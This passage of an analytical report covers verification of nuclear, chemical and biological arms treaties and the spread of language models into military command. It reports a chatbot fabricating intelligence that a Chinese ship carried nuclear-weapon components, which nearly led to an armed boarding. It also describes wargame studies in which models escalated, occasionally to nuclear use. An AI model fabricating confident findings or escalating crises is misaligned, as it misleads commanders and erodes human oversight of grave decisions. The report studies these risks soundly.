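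The proposal also assumes that commercial satellite images would help, because a government could publish them as evidence of cheating without revealing what its own satellites can do. This conflicts with the advice from Mayhew and colleagues to keep disputes private. A state needs publicity to shame a violator, but it may have a better chance of getting an explanation in private.

Such an agreement would probably also be harder for Russia to accept politically than Morić and Korda expect. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed bombers parked in the open at several Russian air bases. A Russian general asked to display more aircraft, with codes to identify them, could object for much the same reasons that Putin objected to inspectors. Even the older, passive arrangement now lacks a legal basis for these weapons, because New START's Article X lapsed with the rest of the treaty. It had forbidden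 each side to interfere with the other's satellites and other technical means of verification.

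## Treaties on materials with civilian uses: nuclear fuel, chemicals and germs, 1968–2001

Only armed forces own intercontinental missiles, so an undeclared missile is a violation wherever it is found. Uranium, phosgene and anthrax bacteria are harder to judge because power stations run on uranium, factories make plastics from phosgene, and laboratories grow anthrax to produce vaccines. Three treaties ban weapons based on such materials but allow their civilian use: the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

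Most states have joined all three treaties. The INF Treaty's method, in which each side inspects the other, would be impractical here because 190 states form nearly 18,000 pairs. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that multilateral agreements used inspectors from an international organisation about ten times as often as bilateral ones did. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects nuclear plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects chemical plants. No organisation inspects biological laboratories for weapons.

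### Accounting for plutonium and uranium

The NPT recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires it to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks. Each such state declares its civilian nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they count, weigh and sample.

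The system concentrates on material because no one can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult to make. Its unit is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment.

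The glossary also estimates how quickly a state could turn each material into bomb parts if everything else were ready. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, pure plutonium compounds one to three weeks, spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Yearly inspections might therefore be enough for a store of fresh, low-enriched power-station fuel, but a state with a plutonium store could make bomb parts about eleven months before the next inspection.

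Inspectors check the accounts with a material balance. Here is one for an invented plant that handles about 800 kilograms of plutonium a year:

| Entry | Plutonium, kg |
|---|---|
| Stock at the start of the year | 120.0 |
| Received | + 800.0 |
| Shipped to customers | − 785.0 |
| Measured waste | − 5.0 |
| Stock that should remain | 130.0 |
| Stock that inspectors find | 127.5 |
| Material unaccounted for | 2.5 |

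The European Nuclear Society's *material unaccounted for* defines the term as the difference between the real inventory and the recorded one. A gap of 2.5 kilograms does not prove theft, because plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes and no instrument is perfect. Suppose the combined measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, or 0.25 per cent of the year's throughput. If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they should investigate any gap above 3.3 kilograms, which would give them about a 99 per cent chance of noticing the removal of 8 kilograms.

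A plant ten times as large, with equally good instruments, has a standard deviation of 20 kilograms and an alarm threshold of 33. Removing 8 kilograms would trigger the alarm about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when nothing has been removed. Japan designed a plant of this size at Rokkasho, to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's list of ways to cheat includes hiding a diversion in the unaccounted-for material, borrowing material from another plant during an inspection, and replacing real fuel with dummy fuel.

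For this reason inspectors also use seals and cameras. If the seal on a container is intact, nobody has opened the container since the last measurement, so inspectors don't need to repeat it. A camera above a storage pond takes pictures at intervals shorter than the time a crew would need to lift out a heavy cask. Both can work all year without an inspector present.

The size of the significant quantity is disputed. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier argument that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower. If 1 kilogram of plutonium is enough for a bomb, inspectors using material accounting would have only about a 13 per cent chance of noticing the loss of that amount, even at the smaller plant. The IAEA still used the higher values in its 2022 glossary.

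An advantage of accounting is that inspectors don't have to prove what missing plutonium is for. The IAEA's definition of diversion includes removal for "purposes unknown", so an unexplained loss counts against a state. However, a state may withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as a submarine's reactor, under a special arrangement with the IAEA. The five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards only at facilities they offer for inspection, so their weapons material is not covered.

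### The plants Iraq did not declare

Iraq had been a party to the NPT since 1969. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared fuel in place. Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment and bomb design in other buildings on the site and elsewhere in the country. The inspectors had routine access only to agreed points in declared facilities. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries had pressed for such limits when the IAEA drafted its standard agreement around 1970, partly because the nuclear-weapon states would not be subject to the same inspections.

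After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. That June, a team near Fallujah photographed trucks driving off with large electromagnets for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. The United States had given up electromagnetic enrichment soon after the Second World War because it was too inefficient, and few people had thought to look for it. Iraq later admitted that after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it had also begun a rushed attempt to extract highly enriched uranium from the fuel it had declared. It hoped to have a bomb before inspectors could stop it, but allied bombing ended the work in January 1991.

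The declared accounts were largely correct but left out most of the programme. Baker counts this as one of several failures of the older safeguards to detect undeclared plants, although each programme became known or ended before it produced a weapon.

North Korea exposed a different weakness. Inspectors could detect a false declaration, but they could not enter undeclared sites without the government's consent. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated several. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the NPT.

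The IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 in 1993. It could introduce some measures under its existing powers, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors already visited. The rest needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to accept. It works as follows:

- The state declares much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment.
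- Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site and check other declared places, normally with 24 hours' notice. If they are already at the site, two hours can be enough.
- They wipe surfaces with cloth and send the samples to laboratories, which can identify single particles of enriched uranium. Such particles are very hard to clean away.
- The host may restrict what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets, but must still help them settle their question.

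A secret enrichment plant needs ore, trained staff and unusual equipment, so its owner now has to keep several declarations consistent with each other and with what foreign intelligence agencies know. Baker notes that these agencies give the IAEA tips voluntarily, and that the protocol makes it much easier politically to follow them up. If the IAEA finds no sign of hidden work, it can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first reached that conclusion in 1999, for one country.

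Baker knows of no major failure in countries where the protocol applies. This record is encouraging, but it comes mostly from states with less to hide, because a state that plans to cheat can decline to sign. Iran, for instance, applied the protocol only from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021.

### Chemicals: banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, defines a chemical weapon by its owner's intended use. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Accounting alone would not have been enough, because chemical companies produce chlorine by the million tonnes and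 nobody could balance the world's stocks closely enough to notice a few missing cylinders.

A water company can legally hold 500 tonnes of chlorine, but fitting one cylinder of it to a bomb makes a chemical weapon. Police may use tear gas to control a riot, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. In November 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* endorsed a Ukrainian report that accused Russian troops of using tear gas in this way. Russia has denied using chemical weapons in Ukraine.

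The criterion also covers poisons that are not on the convention's lists. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. It was already illegal to possess the agent as a weapon, although the members did not add the Novichok family to the lists until 2019.

An inspector cannot see a purpose, however. For routine checks the convention uses three lists, called schedules:

| Schedule | Examples | Civilian use | Main limit or reporting threshold |
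|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | No more than 1 tonne in a country |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and for making mustard gas | Some, in modest quantities | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Very large | 30 tonnes a year |

Members also had to declare and destroy their existing weapons. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) gives the declared total as 72,304 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023 under OPCW supervision. This was the convention's greatest success. Inspectors knew where the weapons were, and the owners had no further use for them.

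Industry was harder to inspect because companies wanted to stay in business. According to the American Chemical Society, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014, and visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. These visits were cooperative and checked that declarations were accurate. The operator of a Schedule 3 plant, for example, gets five days' notice.

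### Managed access and the inspection nobody requests

The convention protects trade secrets through managed access, a set of rules under which the host controls what inspectors see but must still give them enough to judge compliance. If inspectors want to know whether a pesticide factory is making nerve agent, the company may remove confidential papers, switch off control screens and cover unrelated equipment. It can ask the inspectors to search only a set number of rooms, which they choose. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way.

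The same principle applies to samples. The host can insist that the analysis show only whether listed chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present. An instrument's software can compare the sample with a library of listed chemicals and display only the matches. If there are none, the inspectors don't learn what the sample contains, so the company can keep the recipe for a new pesticide secret.

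This is a clever answer to the trade-off between transparency and security, but an unlisted nerve agent would produce no match either. The test covers only listed chemicals, although the treaty's ban covers every toxic chemical. A factory making Novichok could have passed the test before 2019, when Novichok was added to the list.

To catch hidden work, Article IX allows any member to request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The procedure is roughly this:

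1. A state names the site and explains its concern to the OPCW.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but only if three-quarters of its members find the request frivolous or abusive.
3. The accused state hears of the team's arrival at least 12 hours in advance. It cannot refuse the inspection.
4. Within 36 hours of landing, the team reaches the edge of the site and can start monitoring vehicles that leave.
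5. The two sides negotiate managed access, and the host must let the team in within 108 hours of its landing.
6. The inspectors have up to 84 hours to do their work.

A host may thus have five days between learning of the inspection and admitting the inspectors. That is ample time to move documents or a few flasks, but probably too little to dismantle a production line and remove its chemical traces.

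The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) states that no member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. Members had instead asked for less formal missions, in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. Inspectors still train for challenge inspections, but many members have not given the OPCW the information it needs. On 31 May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had yet to tell it where a team should enter the country, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies.

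Andersson Sundén and his colleagues think states avoid requesting inspections when a great power backs the suspect. This explanation fits Syria, which Russia protected, better than Iran, which the United States repeatedly accused in the convention's early years without requesting an inspection. An accuser also risks exposing its intelligence sources, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that they cleared it.

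Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes. OPCW staff soon found gaps in its declaration. In April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have asked for a challenge inspection instead.

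How much Syria had hidden became clearer only after President Assad fell in December 2024. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 sites may have been involved besides the 26 declared. In June 2026 the new government added facilities, materials and munitions to the declaration, but the human rights group SNHR notes that 19 of the OPCW's 26 questions were still open at the end of that month. The UK government's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* records that 42 munitions were destroyed in August. The OPCW had correctly judged the declaration incomplete, but for over a decade it could not establish what was missing.

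### Germs: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first of the two to ban materials according to their purpose. Its members may not develop or hold germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It requires no declarations of current stocks and has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action. The United States had given up its germ weapons in 1969 because it believed they had little military value, and it did not insist on inspections that Moscow would have refused.

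The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and secretly expanded its germ programme at about the time it signed. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which supposedly made medicines and vaccines. It employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American satellite photographs of the plant could not show what was in its fermenters.

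In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines, but their hosts had a peaceful explanation for each item. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain. The visits stopped after a few years, and foreign inspectors never entered Russia's main military laboratories.

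Material accounting would not have helped. Under good conditions some bacteria divide every half hour, so in 20 hours one cell can become about a trillion, which weigh roughly a gram. A laboratory could declare every vial, keep one cell back and grow a new stock the next day. The hidden sample would be too small for any accounting to detect, and the laboratory would lose little by destroying its stock before an inspection, since the sample could replace it.

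### The protocol of 2001

From 1995 a group of the convention's members negotiated a protocol to add some verification. By the spring of 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft. Under it, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, international staff would visit some of them, and a member could ask for an investigation if it suspected a violation.

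On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He said in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. According to the Arms Control Association, he also thought it would do little to deter states from seeking germ weapons. Kellerhals (2001) reports that officials in Washington were also concerned about its effect on the export controls that the United States and its allies applied to biological equipment. The Acronym Institute quoted Mahley as saying that the United States would not support the text "even with changes".

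A simple calculation illustrates the charge that the protocol would detect little. If inspectors made 100 visits a year to 5,000 declared laboratories, each laboratory would be visited on average once every 50 years, and a secret laboratory would not be on the list. Lacey (2001), a senior State Department official for verification, had told Congress two weeks earlier that American policy should start from the difficulty of verifying the convention.

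Supporters of the protocol thought this was the wrong test. They wanted declarations, visits and investigations to make a government less sure that it could hide a weapons programme, even if inspectors might well miss it. James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, accepted at the same congressional hearing that the draft was imperfect, but argued that "our interests would be served and our security enhanced" by completing it, according to the summary published with Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). On the day the United States rejected the protocol, India's ambassador still hoped to conclude it (*Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*, 2001).

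Mahley answered that the Biological Weapons Convention still bound its 143 members without a protocol (US State Department, 2001). This was true, but the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons program while bound by the same convention.

Six weeks later the American press revealed that US agencies had been running secret biodefence projects. In one, officials bought ordinary commercial equipment and built a small germ plant in Nevada to see whether anyone would notice. The project strengthened both sides' arguments. It suggested that a hidden plant would be very hard to find. It also suggested that the United States was doing work that it would have found suspicious in another country and had a reason to keep from inspectors.

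Some observers believe the talks would have failed anyway, because several governments wanted to use the protocol to weaken export controls. In December 2001 the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the convention's review conference was suspended for a year. Governments have never returned to the draft. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (November 2026), Khotcholava still called for measures to strengthen the convention against biological threats, now including AI-enabled ones.

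### What made two of the treaties verifiable

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do states declare? | Civilian nuclear material and plants; under the protocol, also mines, research and equipment | Weapons stocks, and plants that handle enough of a listed chemical | Nothing regularly under the treaty; since 1987, yearly reports that many states do not send |
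| What do inspectors measure? | Weight, isotopes and traces in dust | Declared production and the presence of listed chemicals | Nothing |
| Whom can they surprise? | Operators of declared sites; under the protocol, other sites too | In law, any site; in practice, only declared plants, after notice | Nobody |
| What can they miss? | Small losses at large plants, and hidden plants where the protocol does not apply | Unlisted poisons, small batches and undeclared stocks | Almost anything inside a building |

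Nuclear inspectors benefit most from scarcity, because a state can't buy plutonium from an ordinary supplier or produce it in a garage. Baker therefore looks to specialised chips as a counterpart to plutonium in AI. Most ingredients of chemical weapons are common, so chemical inspectors concentrate on a few chemicals that an arsenal requires but industry seldom needs.

They also benefit from the quantities involved, because an army that plans to use chemical weapons on a battlefield needs tonnes of them, which take tanks, reactors and stores to produce and keep. The convention has been much less useful against assassins, who need only a tiny amount. A starter culture of a germ is just as small, and its owner can grow it into a military stock when needed.

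The number of places to inspect also matters. According to Andersson Sundén and his colleagues, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The chemical inspectors started with a few thousand declared plants. Hospitals, universities, breweries and drug companies all own equipment that could grow germs, and there is no agreed list of them.

Finally, inspections revealed little that could harm the inspected states. Knowing how much fuel a power station holds gives a rival little military advantage, and a chemical company can cover its control panels during an inspection. A biodefence laboratory has a harder choice, because records that prove its work is defensive may also show which germs its country cannot yet protect itself against.

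These physical differences do not fully explain the outcome. Inspectors would have had trouble finding a germ programme under any protocol, but governments never tried the weaker system that supporters of a protocol wanted, so nobody knows how well it would have deterred violations. Governments widened nuclear inspections within six years of the discoveries in Iraq. The Soviet germ programme was larger than Iraq's nuclear programme and stayed hidden for longer, yet the convention it violated still has no routine inspections.

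## Language models enter command systems, 2017–2026

The agreements described so far dealt with weapons, dangerous materials and the conduct of forces. Since 2017 armed forces have been changing the software commanders use to learn what is happening and work out how to respond, which none of those agreements limited. Because most of this happens on classified networks, it is easy to confuse confirmed use with plans or guesswork. Governments publish contracts and plans, companies announce products, and journalists occasionally find out how staff use them.

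No public evidence shows that any country has given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons. In the June 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin, a cyber-policy scholar at Stanford, wrote that nobody had seriously proposed letting a computer make that decision.

### From drone video to chatbots

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 and put Shanahan in charge. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Maven's first programs used computer vision, which labels images and writes no text, to search the footage for vehicles, buildings and people. Google worked on the project but let its contract lapse after thousands of employees protested in 2018. The software company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which puts information from satellites, drones and other sources on one map and helps staff choose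 targets. In 2024 American officers said Maven had helped them find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked its suggestions.

American intelligence agencies began using generative AI, programs that produce text or images, about three years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the agencies still thought of it as a "crazy, drunk friend". In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would offer Anthropic's model, Claude, to American defence and intelligence agencies on networks cleared for secret information. The Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and contracts of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July.

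In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial chatbots. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* quotes the promise that staff could use it to "conduct deep research, format documents, and even analyze video or imagery". A month later Hegseth published an AI Acceleration Strategy. He wanted about three million soldiers and civilian employees to have AI tools at all levels of classification, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The strategy includes Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. An agent is a model connected to tools that can take a series of actions with little supervision.

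The strategy is a plan and does not show how many people use the tools or what they use them for. Hegseth later said that American forces were using "every tool of AI" in the war with Iran. That confirms some wartime use, but he did not name the systems or the tasks.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose, and its officials argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they have bought. Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to drop either restriction.

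At the end of February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes the ban as brief and reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed in May to provide AI technology to the Pentagon.

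The dispute is mainly useful as evidence of how easily a government can change suppliers. A headquarters can replace one company's model with another's without any change that a foreign satellite could photograph. The dispute is not evidence that the military had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon, because the two sides were arguing over permission.

The restrictions were also terms that a company and its customer could rewrite whenever they liked, so a foreign government could not have relied on them.

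### Where the conventional and nuclear networks meet

The Pentagon wants sensors from any of the armed services to be able to send data to whichever commander needs it. It calls this Joint All-Domain Command and Control, and it published a summary of its strategy in March 2022. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications with the joint network. Some satellites and radio links already serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so completely separating the two forces' systems would be expensive and perhaps impossible.

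The summary, which appeared eight months before ChatGPT, makes it plausible that language models could affect nuclear command indirectly. If a model summarises a report on the conventional side, its output could travel across the joint network to officers who advise on nuclear forces. The summary is not evidence that language models are part of nuclear command itself.

In a September 2025 article, Shanahan wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. He also quoted General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who had told the Senate that his command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping the AI subordinate to people. The two statements are compatible only if software that supports a decision is separate from the formal procedure for making it. The public cannot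 tell where Strategic Command draws that line, and Lin notes that outsiders do not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command.

The evidence on China is mostly about research and purchasing. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, studied Chinese military interest in generative AI through military newspapers, academic papers, patent applications and procurement records, which it cautions do not necessarily represent official policy. In 2024 researchers, some from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a version of Meta's Llama model that they had fine-tuned on military dialogue. A paper like this shows that researchers could build the tool, but not whether any headquarters has used it.

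Even less is publicly known about Russia. Its Defence Ministry created a department for AI in 2022, and some Russian drones in Ukraine reportedly recognise targets automatically, but there is little public evidence of language models in Russian headquarters. Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, followed fixed conditions, according to former officers, though writers sometimes call it an early military AI.

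### One report on its way to the President

Suppose that during a crisis, a satellite photo shows that a garage for mobile launchers at another country's missile base is empty. The launchers may be out on a training drive, hidden because their commanders fear an attack, or being prepared to fire. The table traces this information through the American system, and its last column separates confirmed use from reports, plans and inference.

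| Stage | What staff do | What a model could do | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice that the launchers have gone | Label the image | Confirmed for computer vision in conventional operations |
| Fusion | Compare the photograph with intercepted messages and news | Combine the sources and suggest what the cargo or movement means | Press report with unnamed sources, 2026 |
| Reporting | Write an intelligence report | Summarise and draft | GenAI.mil offers drafting; same press report for intelligence |
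| Selection | Decide which reports the commander sees | Rank them by urgency | Inference |
| Options | Draft possible responses | Write and compare options | Planned for conventional forces; inference for nuclear |
| Follow-up | Send a drone to look, or alert a unit | Issue the commands through tools | Planned for conventional forces |
| Decision | Brief the President, who decides | Shape the briefing through all the earlier stages | Inference; nobody has reported a model deciding |

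The photograph probably starts with a caveat, for instance that the unit often trains in this month. If someone shortens or rewrites the report at each of five stages, and the caveat has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each one, it has only a 59 per cent chance of reaching the President. Human staffs lose caveats too, but a model can drop them from thousands of reports a day, in fluent prose that gives no sign of what is missing.

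If two offices each misread 5 per cent of intercepts and their errors are independent, both will misread the same intercept only once in 400 cases. If they use the same model, their errors may coincide almost every time, so the chance that both are wrong could be close to 5 per cent. A commander who sees their reports agree would then have much less confirmation than he thinks.

### The case for caution and the case for use

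At the National Press Club in September 2026, Shanahan said that AI is "increasingly taking actions in the world on our behalf", a danger he added to those of false beliefs and hurried decisions. He thought the previous year's developments had made the risks worse. His earlier article explains how these risks could build up. A small error in one system can spread to others that depend on it, and several models working together can behave in ways that none of their developers planned. An enemy could add to the confusion with a fake video of a president, or with false text aimed at the systems that watch for signs of attack.

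Leaders might not know that any of this had affected them, because an intelligence office that has nothing to do with nuclear weapons may have used the model. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He is more doubtful about agents. He writes that giving an agent a task is much easier than enforcing a list of things it must never do.

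Lin thinks the debate has concentrated too much on the dangers. Staff in nuclear command write papers, and their word processors suggest how to finish a phrase, which is already a use of AI and worries nobody. Giving a machine the launch decision would be absurd. Most serious proposals lie somewhere between, and he gives four examples of where AI might help:

- predicting which parts of a missile or aircraft are about to fail, so that crews can replace them in time
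- planning in peacetime, such as finding the best flight path for a cruise missile
- combining data from the sensors that watch a region for an air attack
- offering commanders possible courses of action before or during a war.

Lin sorts such uses by asking how serious a failure would be, whether businesses already use AI for similar work, whether people have time to review the result, and whether they have a clear way to judge it. He also asks whether staff could isolate a failed system and limit the damage. Maintenance does well on all of these. A mechanic can inspect the part, and a wrong prediction usually costs a little money. A summary for a President with ten minutes to decide does badly, since nobody has time to check it and the correct answer may not be known until much later.

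Lin also describes what could go wrong with his third example, an AI responsible for combining all the sensor data. He argues that it would almost certainly have mistaken the training data that caused the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a good training exercise supplies exactly the data that a real attack would. This depends somewhat on how the system is connected. An AI with its own link to the satellite and radar stations might have found, as the officers did, that the stations had detected nothing, but an AI that received only what was on the command post's screens could not have.

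The two men disagree less than their emphasis suggests. Shanahan, like Lin, expects AI to be valuable in weapon safety and design. The difficult part is Lin's condition that staff can isolate a system when it fails. Shanahan mainly argues that the connections between military networks are so numerous, and so poorly mapped, that nobody can be sure a system is isolated. He therefore recommends that governments trace where AI output goes before deciding which uses carry little risk.

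### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. It caused deaths long before language models existed. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. A person was in control of the weapon throughout, but British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that Patriot crews trained to react quickly and trust the system.

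Better software does not necessarily solve this, because people check less as they come to trust it. In a hypothetical intelligence office, a model drafts 1,000 reports a month, and 10 contain a serious error. Wary analysts catch nine, and one reaches commanders. A new version cuts the number of flawed reports to five, but after months of good results the analysts read less carefully and catch only two. Three flawed reports now reach commanders each month, up from one.

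A Patriot crew saw a symbol on a screen, whereas a language model can produce a paragraph of reasons, and can do so as fluently for a false conclusion as for a true one. Shanahan expects automation bias to be strongest when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous, both of which are true of most nuclear crises.

### The Chinese ship

The most serious publicly reported case of a language model misleading commanders comes from the war with Iran. On 18 September 2026 Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN investigation, described how American forces had prepared that spring to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. A fuller account of their findings is in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*:

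1. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest.
2. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined secret intercepts with public information and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which then circulated in the military.
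4. Commanders planned to intercept the ship. Armed troops prepared to board it, and aircraft took off.
5. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered the mistake.

CNN's sources are all unnamed. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), four of them described the plan to intercept the ship, two said that troops were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were in the air. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The other news outlets cited here relied on CNN and added no witnesses. A Defense Department official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

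The central claim is therefore credible but unconfirmed. The statement that the report "almost started a war" has weaker support, because it is one source's opinion. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks until an inspection in a Saudi port found nothing. Intelligence agencies can therefore make this mistake without AI. China was furious about the *Yinhe*, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding in the middle of a regional war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port, but nobody can say how China would have responded.

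If the account is right, the third step did as much harm as the second. An analyst can recognize a chatbot's answer on the screen. But once the analyst had put it into the standard format, officers received the kind of document they were used to trusting, and apparently nothing in it prompted them to ask how the analyst had reached the conclusion. The disclosure that Shanahan proposed in September 2025 for nuclear assessments might have prompted them to ask sooner. Human review worked, but only when the operation was about to begin.

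The working conditions CNN's sources described would make another such incident more likely. Different parts of the military use different tools, with no common standard for checking their output, and managers want reports faster. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several sources said younger analysts were more inclined to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, and that one said similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

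A Chinese officer watching the episode could have seen aircraft and an armed boarding party approaching a ship, but not the error in a chatbot's answer that had caused the approach. He would probably have looked for a political motive in Washington.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers cannot watch a model at work in a real crisis, so several groups have tested models in simulated ones. In an early experiment, published in January 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of a single model play eight invented countries for 14 turns, with 27 possible actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. They tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and ran each ten times in each of three scenarios: a peaceful start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The most violent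 was a version of GPT-4 without the extra training that turns a raw model into a well-behaved chatbot. No people played the game, so the results cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been.

Max Lamparth and colleagues added that comparison later in 2024. They gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams drawn from 214 national security experts, and had OpenAI's models respond to the same situation. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts', but they could be more aggressive, and they varied with the model and how the researchers set up the task. When a model simulated a team's discussion, the simulated players hardly argued. Telling the model that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference.

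The models in both experiments are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, used the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Payne objects that earlier studies mostly relied on single decisions or simple payoffs, and so could not show how reputation develops over a long crisis. This is a fairer criticism of Lamparth's experiment than of Rivera's, which lasted 14 turns.

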